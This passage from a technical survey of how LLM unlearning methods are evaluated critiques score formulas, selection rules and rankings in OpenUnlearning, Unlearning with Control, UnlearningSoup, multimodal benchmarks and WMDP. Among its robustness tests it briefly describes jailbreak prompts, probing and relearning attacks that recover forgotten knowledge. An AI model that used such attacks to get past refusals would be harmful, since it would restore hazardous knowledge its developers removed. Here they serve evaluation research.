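3 / (1/0.31 + 1/1.00 + 1/0.99) = 0.57

Without privacy, it should be lower:

2 × 0.31 × 0.99 / (0.31 + 0.99) = 0.47

Rounding cannot explain a difference of 0.11. Most likely, the reference row was copied from the first table and its overall score was not recalculated. The methods' scores in the second table agree with the formula to within about 0.01.

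The error makes the two-part score look more reliable than it is. Four methods (GradDiff, AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO) score above the retrained model's printed 0.58. RMU and SimNPO also score above the corrected 0.47, bringing the total to six of eight. If the retrained model is the ideal, these methods cannot all have unlearned better than it did. GradDiff's lead of 0.40 over the retrained model mostly measures how far it has over-unlearned.

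Choosing the method that scores closest to 0.47 would be an unreliable alternative, because too much forgetting can offset low utility. SimNPO is closest, at 0.49, and resembles the retrained model on both parts. RMU is almost as close, at 0.53, even though it forgets much more than the retrained model and its utility is only 0.61.

Including privacy in the score puts the retrained model above all eight methods, but another model could still score higher. A hypothetical model with a memorization score of 0.47, a privacy score of 0.80 and a utility of 0.99 would get 0.68, compared with the retrained model's 0.58. A model can still raise its three-part score through some over-unlearning, as long as its privacy score does not fall too much.

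### Choosing configurations without privacy

The selection rule also favoured over-unlearning. OpenUnlearning chose each method's configuration by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, which is also the score used in the ranking without privacy. That ranking therefore shows each method's best configuration, while the ranking with privacy uses configurations chosen for a different score.

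Suppose GradDiff had another configuration with a memorization score of 0.35, a privacy score of 0.70 and a utility of 0.95.

| GradDiff configuration | Score used for selection | Score with privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| Hypothetical, more cautious | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The selection rule would reject the cautious configuration, although it would have come first in the ranking that includes privacy. The published tables do not show whether any of GradDiff's trials came close to such a configuration. It is plausible that one did, because Ramakrishna and colleagues saw gradient difference reach the ideal attack result before it over-unlearned, though with a different model and dataset. Researchers could test this on the checkpoints that Dorna and colleagues released.

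In a real but milder example from Cai and colleagues, the same rule picked the setting with the lowest privacy score of the seven, 0.74, while the others scored 0.82 to 1.00. With privacy included, the chosen setting's overall score was 0.58, only slightly below the best setting's 0.60.

According to the slides, the ranking of methods depends heavily on how the models are tuned. Comparing the two published tables does not test this, because they use the same configurations and differ only in the formula. A test would need a third table with configurations chosen by a different rule.

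### Which metrics may a developer tune on?

Dorna and colleagues argue that developers can legitimately tune an unlearning method on the forget set, the data that the model should lose. In most of machine learning, tuning on the test data is a mistake because the aim is to do well on new data. In unlearning, the aim is to remove specific data, and the developer knows exactly which data that is. The developer can therefore measure the model on the forget set, adjust the method and measure again to make sure that the data is gone before release.

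OpenUnlearning does not allow tuning on metrics that need a retrained model or a perfectly matched set of unseen examples, so it uses the privacy metrics only in the final evaluation. A developer who had a retrained model could release that model instead, and a method tuned on such metrics would get a benchmark score that nobody could reproduce in practice.

The argument for tuning on the forget set is convincing with regard to the data, but the metrics are imperfect. Even extraction strength, the best of them, scores only 0.68 under relearning. If a developer tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best score, some of the improvement may come from making the knowledge harder for that metric to detect. Forget-set metrics not used in tuning would help reveal this.

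The argument also does not cover utility. Utility metrics are meant to represent everything else the model can do, including on questions nobody has tested. This requires generalization, so the usual objection to tuning on the reported test applies. OpenUnlearning uses the same utility score for tuning and reporting.

Leaving out privacy also means that the selection rule can't detect when a method should stop. Dorna and colleagues conclude that unlearning should stop once the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, but the memorization score keeps rising past that point. A developer without a retrained model could still use a rough target. In the paper's version of the Truth Ratio, 0.5 means the model has no preference between the right and wrong answer, so a value far below 0.5 is a warning sign. A retrained model might not score exactly 0.5, though, because some wrong answers are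 more plausible than others.

Dorna and colleagues leave open which metrics researchers may use to select models and whether these must differ from those in the final ranking. They raise these questions while criticizing Unlearning with Control, an earlier comparison that relied on extraction strength alone. They acknowledge that their own comparison shares its limitations to a smaller degree.

### Did every method get 27 trials?

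The appendix lists the values that Dorna and colleagues tried for each method, and these do not always multiply to the stated 27 trials.

| Methods | Values tried | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 5 learning rates × 4 retain weights | 20 |
| SimNPO | 3 learning rates × 2 × 2 × 2 values of other settings | 24 |
| NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, UNDIAL | 3 learning rates × 3 × 3 values of other settings | 27 |
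| RMU | 3 learning rates × 3 steering strengths × 3 layers | 27 |

The total is 199 combinations instead of 216. The SimNPO list also gives two sets of values for the same symbol, so at least one entry has a typo, and the appendix may not record every trial. At 15 minutes per run, the 17 missing trials would have taken a little over four hours.

The smaller budget probably did not cause GradDiff's reversal. GradDiff ranked first without privacy even though no method had fewer trials, and more trials could only have raised its score in that ranking, because the rule picks the configuration with the highest score without privacy. More trials could have moved GradDiff up or down in the ranking with privacy, because the rule would have chosen a configuration with more forgetting and the same utility even if its privacy score was still lower.

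Even with an equal number of trials, the searches would have differed in width. The highest learning rate for UNDIAL is 30 times the lowest, while for the other seven methods it is five times the lowest. GradDiff's trials covered that narrower range in finer steps and included retain weights of up to 10, compared with 5 for NPO, IdkDPO and AltPO. GradDiff got its high memorization score because a setting that forgot more ranked higher under the selection rule than the available settings that protect the retain set more strongly.

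## Multimodal unlearning: metrics that rank the same methods differently

Leaving out one of OpenUnlearning's three scores reversed its ranking. Researchers studying multimodal models, which process images as well as text, have tried to measure how often metrics disagree in this way and to find weights that resolve the disagreement.

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) study visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. In an early version of the paper, they apply four methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, on three benchmarks with three random seeds, producing 36 unlearned models. The methods are gradient ascent, training on random labels, further training on the retain set alone, and SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

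Two of the five metrics measure distance from the retrained model. Activation distance compares the models' internal activations, and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares their output probabilities. The table lists the averages, with the paper's composite score, UQS, in the last column.

| Method | Forget accuracy (lower is better) | Retain accuracy (higher) | Membership attack (lower) | Activation distance (lower) | JS divergence (lower) | UQS (higher) |
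|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.282 | 106.2 | 0.065 | 0.637 |
| Random labels | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.338 | 41.6 | 0.039 | 0.628 |
| SalUn | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.322 | 51.0 | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Retain-set training | 0.622 | 0.580 | 0.351 | 87.4 | 0.157 | 0.590 |

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

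tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed rankings a tau of −1. At 0, agreements and disagreements are equally common.

In the table, the membership attack ranks gradient ascent first, followed by SalUn, random labels and retain-set training. Activation distance ranks random labels first, then SalUn, retain-set training and gradient ascent. The rankings agree on only two of the six pairs of methods: both put SalUn and random labels ahead of retain-set training. Tau is therefore (2 − 4) / 6 = −0.33.

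Khan and colleagues report an average tau of 0.086 between their metrics, compared with 0.158 for unimodal classification. If there are no ties, two metrics rank on average about 54% and 58% of method pairs in the same order, respectively. Agreement is poor in both settings, and the difference between them is small.

They attribute the disagreement to two groups of metrics that tend to rank methods in opposite orders. Forget and retain accuracy are based on the model's answers, while activation distance and JS divergence measure how closely it resembles the retrained model. Tau between forget accuracy and activation distance is −0.26. However, metrics from different groups can also agree, as retain accuracy and JS divergence do on five of the six pairs in the averages above.

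The benchmarks are also weak evidence for the early version's claim that the disagreement is structural. In the one run with published results for each benchmark, every method has a forget accuracy of 0 on MLLMU-Bench and 1 on UnLOK-VQA, and retain accuracy does not vary on either. Accuracy differs between methods only on MMUBench, where gradient ascent has a forget accuracy of 0.867 and the other three have 0.833, a gap that one question out of 30 would produce. Gradient ascent also has the smallest activation distance on MMUBench, at 9. It comes last on the average because of the other two benchmarks, since the model had nothing to forget on MLLMU-Bench and did not forget anything on UnLOK-VQA.

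Averaging two metrics that disagree can remove the information in both. Suppose three methods score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one metric and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on another. All three average 0.6, so a tiny difference on a third metric would decide the ranking. In practice, gradient ascent ranks first of four methods on the membership attack and last on activation distance, so its average rank is 2.5, exactly in the middle. A reader who saw only that average would think it was mediocre on both metrics.

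### Weights estimated from data

The Unified Quality Score (UQS) tries to avoid this by giving more weight to the metrics that best predict agreement with a retrained model:

UQS = *w*₁(1 − forget accuracy) + *w*₂(retain accuracy) + *w*₃(1 − membership attack) + *w*₄ exp(−activation distance / 100) + *w*₅(1 − JS divergence)

The exponential turns a distance with no upper limit into a score between 0 and 1. Khan and colleagues base each metric's weight on its rank correlation with the retrained reference, averaged over five overlapping subsets of the 36 models. They raise any correlation below 0.01 to 0.01, then divide each value by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

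Retain accuracy gets a weight of 0.656 and the membership attack 0.304, while the other three metrics get 0.014 each. Forget accuracy had a correlation of −0.418, so models with lower forget accuracy tended to be further from the reference. Khan and colleagues attribute this to collapse, because a collapsed model also fails the forget-set questions.

Retain accuracy makes up most of the resulting score, but gradient ascent ranks first because of the membership attack. It scores slightly lower than random labels on retain accuracy and better on the attack. However, the attack's correlation with the reference was not statistically significant (p = 0.189), so the data give little support for the weight that produces this ranking.

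Other weights change the result. Recalculating UQS from the averages with equal weights gives 0.660 for random labels, 0.646 for SalUn and 0.599 for gradient ascent, which drops to third. For users who care most about utility, Khan and colleagues suggest putting all the weight on retain accuracy, and random labels also wins under that weighting. For users who care most about privacy, they suggest splitting the weight equally between forget accuracy and the membership attack. Gradient ascent wins under those weights, but half of its score comes from the metric they had just found to point the wrong way.

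They also tried 100 random sets of weights and found an average tau of 0.647 with the UQS ranking, which they consider robust. With four methods, that is about one reversed pair out of six, which changes the winner if the reversed pair is the top two.

### The choice of target

A retrained model is not a single target, because another model can resemble it in some ways but not others. The clearest evidence of this is in the later version of the paper, which does not use UQS in its conclusions and sets three conditions for a valid evaluation: the original model must have memorized the forget set, with no duplicates of it in the retain set; the scorer must measure correctness; and the code must carry out the intended training. MLLMU-Bench fails the first condition.

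Khan and colleagues then evaluate 234 new models, made with six methods, three learning rates and three base models. They call a model "healthy" if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70, and 170 of the models are. The next table shows what the UQS procedure would do with forget accuracy in each case. The last column is inferred from the published correlations.

| Models | Meaning of "close to the retrained model" | Correlation for forget accuracy | Weight under the UQS rule |
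|---|---|---|---|
| 36 early models | The early version's retrained reference | −0.42 | Minimum |
| 170 healthy models | Similar forget and retain accuracy | +0.47 | Above the minimum |
| The same 170 | Similar activations on the forget set | −0.57 | Minimum |
| The same 170 | Similar output probabilities on the forget set | −0.66 | Minimum |

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the +0.47 correlation arises partly because forget accuracy is one of the two numbers in that target. But the choice of target also matters without any correlations. Of the 170 healthy models, 132 are closer than the original model to the retrained model's accuracies, while 159 are further than the original from its activations. Whether unlearning helped therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to match the retrained model's accuracies or its activations.

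The weights also depend on the mix of models in the calibration set. Among the 64 collapsed models, the correlation between forget accuracy and distance from the retrained accuracies was between −0.88 and −0.99, whereas it was positive among the healthy models. Adding more collapsed models would therefore lower the weight of forget accuracy, even with the same metrics.

Estimated weights can still show which metrics predict a stated target, but they can't justify the target, because that depends on the purpose of unlearning.

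Weights also cannot make up for something that no metric measures. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues trained models on several orderings of the answer options and later tested them with the options in new orders. The unlearned models seemed to have forgotten some questions in ScienceQA, a set of science questions, but they answered 25% of these correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model.

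### Two methods tied at 0.647

*Open-MMUnlearning* compares ten methods on MLLMU-Bench with a simpler rule, the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness. Forgetting combines wrong answers, low probability for the correct answer and similarity to the retrained model. Utility covers the retain set and seven general benchmarks. Robustness has three equally weighted parts:

- **Model side:** whether the knowledge returns after quantization or relearning, or remains readable in the model's internal states.
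- **Input side:** whether text-only questions, altered images or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) recover it.
- **Output side:** membership inference attacks.

GradDiff (GD in the paper's results) ties for first place with MIP-Editor, which locates the chains of neurons that carry the unwanted knowledge, blocks them and retrains only those neurons.

| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Model side | Input side | Output side | Overall |
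|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.894 | 0.767 | 0.619 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.828 | 0.676 | 0.814 | 0.647 |
| Original | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.835 | 0.631 | 0.812 | 0.622 |
| Retrained | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.688 | 0.799 | 0.638 |

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing a model's weights would probably prefer GradDiff. Anyone can quantize or retrain published weights, and GradDiff does better against such changes and against hostile inputs. MIP-Editor suits a company that has to delete personal data from a working product, because it keeps more utility and does much better on the membership attacks. However, its score of 0.814 on those attacks is barely better than the original model's 0.812, so MIP-Editor avoids the damage GradDiff does on this metric but hardly improves on the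 model before unlearning.

The reference rows cast more serious doubt on the forgetting score. The original and retrained models differ by only 0.009, so the score barely reflects the change that unlearning should make. GradDiff scores 0.085 above the retrained model. This is consistent with MLLMU-Bench's failure in Khan and colleagues' check. The original model did learn something, though, because one of the framework's metrics separates models trained with and without the target knowledge almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice accuracy, which feed into both forgetting and robustness, have AUCs of only 0.63 and 0.60.

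Models that cannot answer anything also score well on robustness. Gradient ascent has the highest robustness of the ten methods, at 0.881, but its utility is only 0.066. The paper suggests that its apparent robustness may partly reflect general damage to the model. Even with a utility of zero, gradient ascent would have an overall score of 0.552, still ahead of last-placed SMFA at 0.546.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the weights

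*Open-MMUnlearning* states that its ranking depends on the aggregation rule but does not publish a ranking under another rule. Readers can test this dependence using only the published scores, by dropping one component at a time, replacing the arithmetic mean, or varying the weights.

The table gives the published ranks, then recalculated ranks that do not come from the paper. An equals sign marks a tie. The harmonic mean, which Dorna and colleagues used, replaces the arithmetic mean.

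| Method | Published | Without forgetting | Without utility | Without robustness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1= | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| MIP-Editor | 1= | 1 | 4= | 3 | 1 |
| UNDIAL | 3 | 2 | 7= | 2 | 2 |
| RMU | 4= | 4 | 7= | 5 | 4 |
| MMUnlearner | 4= | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| NPO | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| MANU | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| KL minimization | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient ascent | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
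| SMFA | 10 | 10 | 4= | 9 | 9 |
| **Tau with published ranking** | | **0.60** | **0.07** | **0.87** | **0.64** |

Tied pairs count as neither agreement nor disagreement here, so the highest possible tau is 0.96. Robustness has little effect on the order. Without utility, gradient ascent ranks first, and the ranking has almost nothing in common with the published one.

The harmonic mean breaks the tie in favour of MIP-Editor and drops GradDiff to fifth, because it is most sensitive to the lowest score, which is utility for every method. It also raises MANU, which prunes neurons, from seventh to third. But MANU's forgetting score of 0.684 is slightly below the original model's, so penalising low utility can favour a method that has barely changed the model.

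Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, provide a general approach to the third test. They argue that weights express a judgement about importance, and ask what share of the acceptable weights would give the same ranking. In their example, a committee scores job candidate A at 97 for aptitude and 95 for experience, and candidate B at 99 and 89. A stays ahead until aptitude has 75% of the weight. Requiring exactly the same ranking can be too strict for a long list, where a swap between two weak candidates may not matter. They therefore give partial credit to similar rankings and let users decide which changes matter, so a user who cares only about the winner can ignore changes below first place.

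Applied to the winner in *Open-MMUnlearning*, with every combination of the three weights equally likely, this test gives the following shares (recalculated from the published scores):

| Winner | All possible weights | Each weight at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| MIP-Editor | 35% | 54% |
| GradDiff | 31% | 46% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 0% |
| UNDIAL | 10% | 0% |

No other method wins under any weights. Requiring at least 20% for each component rules out gradient ascent, which has almost no utility left, but doesn't decide between the two tied methods. If utility and robustness have equal weights, GradDiff wins when forgetting has more than a third of the total weight, and MIP-Editor wins when it has less.

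The weights inside each component also matter. Without the membership attacks, GradDiff's overall score would be 0.671 and MIP-Editor's 0.640. These tests don't cover checkpoint selection, which the framework bases on the mean of forgetting and utility.

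## Unlearning with Control: comparing methods at equal retained performance

Whether GradDiff or MIP-Editor ranks higher depends on the weight given to forgetting, and no calculation can settle which weight is right. One way to avoid choosing a weight is to hold retained performance fixed. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) do this with a procedure they call Unlearning with Control. They bring every unlearned model back to about the same retained performance, then compare only how much each has forgotten.

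### Gradient ascent forgets more, NPO keeps more

The procedure measures both forgetting and retention with extraction strength (ES), which should be low on the forget set and high on other TOFU authors. The following results are for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split.

| Model | ES on forget set (lower is better) | ES on retained authors (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.774 | 0.828 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 |
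| NPO | 0.089 | 0.499 |

Neither method dominates the other. The gradient ascent model is useless, but a dominance comparison does not exclude it because it has the lowest possible ES on the forget set.

The two methods end up so far apart because their updates change differently during training. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of each token's probability *p*, and the gradient of log *p* contains the factor 1/*p*. As *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.01, this factor rises from 2 to 100, so the updates can keep growing after the model has forgotten the text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, blame this factor for most of the damage to the rest of the model. NPO multiplies its updates by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the forget text becomes less likely. On the 5% split, the average weight drops to almost zero soon after the first epoch, so training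 practically stops while the model can still reproduce some of the text.

### Mixing the weights from before and after unlearning

To restore retained performance, Wang and colleagues average the original and unlearned models, weight by weight:

mixed model = (1 − α) × original model + α × unlearned model

With α = 0 this is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the unlearned one. In their plots, both ES scores generally fall smoothly as α rises. The procedure has four steps:

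1. Measure the original model's ES on 400 questions about retained authors that no method trains on during unlearning.
2. Set the share of that ES that every model must keep. Wang and colleagues use 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B.
3. Search for the largest α that meets this level, so that the mixture gives up as little forgetting as possible.
4. Compare the mixed models' ES on the forget set.

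For Llama-2-7B, the required level is 0.90 × 0.828 = 0.745. After calibration on the 5% split, gradient ascent has an ES of 0.703 on the forget set, compared with 0.774 for the original model and 0.110 for NPO. Restoring the gradient ascent model's other abilities therefore brings back nearly everything it had unlearned, and NPO is clearly better on this split.

The calibration is not exact, though. The NPO mixture keeps 87% of the original ES on retained authors and the gradient ascent mixture keeps 94%. Of the 18 main results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's original wording, seven fall below the 90% level. This may be because the published search algorithm returns the last α it tried, even if that α failed the check. The calibration error is probably too small to explain the gap between gradient ascent and NPO, but closer results are less certain.

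### Why extraction strength?

Wang and colleagues wanted a metric that works on any text without a retrained model, a GPT-4 judge or specially written questions. They compared five candidates: perplexity, ROUGE, exact memorization, ES, and the divergence from the original model's predictions. They calculated each one before and after four attacks:

- **Jailbreaking** adds instructions to the prompt, such as telling the model not to apologize.
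- **Probing** trains a simple decoder to read answers from the model's intermediate layers.
- **Relearning** trains the model on the forget set for one epoch.
- **Token noising** replaces 5% of the tokens in the reference text with random ones.

The test covered two base models, three splits and four unlearning methods. For each metric, Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores before and after an attack. They accept that an attack may raise the scores, as long as the models stay in roughly the same order. ES was the most robust metric under relearning and probing, and was close to perplexity and exact memorization under the other two attacks. ROUGE was the least robust overall.

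A high correlation is a fairly weak requirement. If an attack raised one model's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and another's from 0.3 to 0.6, their order would be the same, but the scores before the attack would have reflected only half of what the attacker could recover from each model. ES also came first in the stricter test by Dorna and colleagues, but their version of probing was uninformative because the probed models performed so badly that almost every metric got a perfect robustness score.

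### Older methods do well once tuned

The table below gives ES on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after calibration, so lower is better.

| Method | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 |
| Gradient difference | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 |
| KL minimization | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 |
| Preference optimization | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 |
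| NPO | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 |

Gradient ascent with a retain term, either gradient difference or KL minimization, is the best method on every split. Wang and colleagues also ran Phi-1.5 and tested both models on paraphrased text, for 12 comparisons in total. Gradient difference or KL minimization comes first in seven, plain gradient ascent in three and NPO in two. Wang and colleagues discount some of plain gradient ascent's wins as overfitting. On Phi-1.5's 5% split, for instance, it has the lowest ES on the original wording, but its ES on the paraphrases is 0.235, almost the same as the 0.237 before unlearning.

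These results depend heavily on the weight of the retain term. The next table gives ES on the forget set for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, again after calibration.

| Retain weight | Gradient difference | KL minimization | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.690 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.339 | 0.699 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.410 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.095 | 0.476 |
| 20 | 0.560 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.349 | 0.044 |
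| 100 | 0.745 | 0.397 | 0.102 |

Suppose a paper introduces NPO with a tuned weight of 20 and compares it with gradient difference at a weight of 1. NPO would appear to leave only a quarter as much of the forget set in the model (0.110 vs. 0.436). With a weight of 4, gradient difference scores 0.090 and NPO's advantage disappears. NPO would also look poor if a paper used it as an untuned baseline, because it scores 0.606 at its originally suggested weight of 1.

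The older methods caught up with the newer ones despite having fewer tuning settings. The tuning tables list eight settings each for gradient difference and KL minimization, 18 for NPO and 21 for RMU.

But the results don't show that the older methods are generally better. Wang and colleagues chose one retain weight per method for both models and all three splits: 2 for gradient difference, 10 for KL minimization and 20 for NPO. If they had chosen the best weight for each split, NPO would lead on the 5% split with 0.044, although that mixture also falls slightly short of the 90% level. The older methods would still lead on the other two splits.

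The scores are also noisy. One NPO setting appears in two tuning tables, with a forget-set ES of 0.497 in one and 0.606 in the other. KL minimization's 0.015 lead over NPO on the 5% split therefore means very little.

Routine training choices can matter as much as the choice of method. When Wang and colleagues trained KL minimization for three epochs instead of five, its ES on the 5% split fell from 0.095 to 0.005. On the 10% split, ES fell from 0.279 to 0.073 when they made the model's predictions less confident by dividing its raw token scores by 2 in the forgetting term.

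### Does the order depend on the retention level?

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 5% split at three retention levels and report that the ranking stays the same, but it changes in their figures for Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Keep 40% | Keep 60% | Keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL minimization | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.330 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.701 |
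| NPO | 0.189 | 0.281 | 0.116 |
| RMU | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.400 |
| Preference optimization | 0.212 | 0.368 | 0.549 |

KL minimization leads or ties at every level, but gradient ascent drops from third place to last and NPO rises from fourth to second. NPO's rise may not be real, because a stricter level should leave more of the forget set in the model, yet NPO's ES on that set is lower at 90% than at 40%. Its mixture at the 40% level also keeps 65% of the original ES on retained authors, so its retained performance doesn't match that of the other methods. Gradient ascent's fall is more convincing because it also drops behind RMU and preference optimization.

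Few developers would accept a model that keeps only 40% of what it should. Comparing levels such as 90%, 95% and 99% would be more useful, and a small change there could still affect the ranking of methods. Comparing methods over all levels of utility avoids having to choose one level.

### A model that the method did not produce

The calibrated score describes a mixture rather than the model that the unlearning method produced. Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to tuning because a small change in a hyperparameter can change the model a lot, and each new setting requires another training run. They also suggest that developers could use mixing in practice, even to make plain gradient ascent usable. The calibrated score is the relevant one for developers who do this, but those who release the unlearned model as it is will not use the mixtures being ranked.

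Calibration also doesn't correct for stopping training at the wrong time. Both KL minimization scores above, 0.005 after three epochs and 0.095 after five, are calibrated. Mixing follows a straight line between two sets of weights, and that line need not pass through the models produced during training. So a method trained for too long may score worse than an earlier checkpoint of the same run.

### What extraction strength misses

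ES on the retain set measures only how well the model can recite answers about other invented authors, so a mixture could meet the 90% level and still have lost general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

The lowest forget score is always the best, so over-unlearning counts as an advantage and a model that outputs gibberish gets a perfect score. Dorna and colleagues combine ES with other metrics, including membership attacks, which can detect over-unlearning, and a fluency check on answers about the forgotten authors. Gradient difference, one of the strongest methods in Unlearning with Control, comes last in their ranking when they include privacy.

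*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, which shares two authors with Unlearning with Control, offers a partial defence, though not as a direct reply. It defines the goal as erasing as much of the targeted knowledge as possible instead of imitating a retrained model, and says the two goals usually lead to similar outcomes. By that definition, going past the retrained model is not a mistake in itself. However, the reversal in OpenUnlearning's rankings is evidence that the outcomes can differ a lot, and the defence does not cover fluency.

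### UnlearningSoup: interpolation in place of repeated tuning

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, make mixing part of the unlearning method. They found that the training loss is a poor guide to when unlearning has gone far enough. It changes steadily in one direction, while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then gets worse. They also found that models from runs with different seeds or learning rates are close enough in weight space for a mixture to be better than any of them. They compare candidates by this score, where lower is better:

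deviation = 100 × √(ES on forget set² + (1 − ES on retain set)²)

The score is the distance from a perfect model, which would have an ES of 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set. With the earlier Llama-2-7B figures, the original model would score 79, the collapsed gradient ascent model 100 and the calibrated NPO mixture 30. Unlike Unlearning with Control, this rule lets a gain on one set offset a loss on the other, but it does not favour a collapsed model.

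The paper's main procedure, EfficientSoup, trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed. It searches for the best mixture of the original model and the better unlearned model, then for the best mixture of that result and the other unlearned model. The two searches test six to eight mixtures in total. Testing a mixture is much faster than training a model. For gradient difference on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a training run takes 10.45 minutes and an ES measurement takes 3 seconds.

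Yang and colleagues compare this with ordinary tuning over seven runs. These are the results for the same Llama model on TOFU's 10% split. The combined score covers forgetting and retention, and an LLM judge rates the quality of answers to forget-set questions. Higher is better on both.

| Method | Combined score, tuned | Combined score, EfficientSoup | Answer quality, tuned | Answer quality, EfficientSoup |
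|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS-T | 7.81 | 8.15 | 7.69 | 7.86 |
| LUNAR | 7.29 | 7.62 | 7.48 | 7.70 |
| SimNPO | 6.89 | 7.10 | 4.98 | 6.13 |
| WGA | 6.75 | 7.49 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| SatImp | 6.67 | 7.38 | 0.80 | 2.48 |
| GradDiff | 6.12 | 7.36 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 5.72 | 7.08 | 4.45 | 5.27 |

WGA is gradient ascent with a correction for the 1/*p* factor, and BS-T, LUNAR and SatImp are other recent methods. EfficientSoup raises the combined score of all seven methods, both here and on the five other models that Yang and colleagues tested. Here it also narrows the gap between the best and worst methods from 2.09 to 1.06 and moves SimNPO from third place to sixth. Part of the apparent difference between methods therefore comes from how well seven tuning runs happened to suit them.

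For GradDiff, compute falls from 1.27 to 0.40 GPU-hours. This reduction of about 70% comes almost entirely from training two models instead of seven, so it would be smaller compared with a search that trained fewer than seven models.

A second procedure, PerformanceSoup, is for developers who have already done the tuning. It ranks the seven models by their deviation and adds them one at a time to a weighted average, keeping a model only if the average does not get worse. On TOFU this adds at most 1% to the compute. Selecting models helped more than weighting them when Yang and colleagues tested the procedure on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A plain average of all candidates had a combined score of 5.98, which rose to 6.95 with selection and 7.11 with both selection and weights.

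The combined score is questionable because it is the root mean square of forgetting and retention, which rewards imbalance. A model that scores 1 on one and 0 on the other would get 0.71 and beat a model that scores 0.70 on both. The search is also based on ES, which is part of the combined score, although this applies equally to the tuned models. The separate results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Yang and colleagues applied EfficientSoup to the seven methods on MUSE's news and books and on a test of hazardous knowledge. In 20 of 21 cases, the mixture dominates the tuned model on forgetting and utility. The exception is SimNPO on the news articles, where forgetting gets slightly worse.

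Mixing the original weights back in could also make forgotten knowledge easier to recover. Yang and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, questions in other languages and relearning. The mixtures were about as robust as the tuned models overall, but relearning worked better on some mixtures and worse on others.

The judge's ratings support the objection that ES misses damage to fluency. GradDiff's mixture has a higher combined score than NPO's or SimNPO's, but its answers score 1.02 for quality, compared with 5.27 and 6.13. Forgetting does not have to lower quality, since BS-T and LUNAR both score above 7, compared with 5.05 for the original model.

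## Removing hazardous knowledge: one score per model or a frontier per method

Extraction strength measures whether a model can recite a particular text. A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks is more concerned with facts, which could come from thousands of texts, and usually tests for that knowledge with multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard set of questions, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

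### Hazardous questions and general ones

WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

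The unlearning methods train on biology papers and GitHub documents about the same topics as these questions, but not on the questions themselves, so the benchmark tests whether forgetting carries over from the documents to the questions. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity, because they were unsure whether removing the chemistry knowledge was worth the harm to the model's general abilities.

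Unlearning should lower a model's accuracy on WMDP without changing its accuracy on MMLU, a general test with 57 subjects. Researchers still use this pairing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy than RMU on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher accuracy on MMLU, for two different models. Readers need no rule for combining the numbers when one method dominates another by doing better on both tests, as here, but most comparisons are less clear.

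### Why 25% counts as zero

Random guessing scores about 25% on any four-option test, so a successfully unlearned model and a model that has lost all its abilities will both score about 25% on WMDP. Only MMLU can distinguish the two, and the model that has lost its abilities will score about 25% on that test too, not zero.

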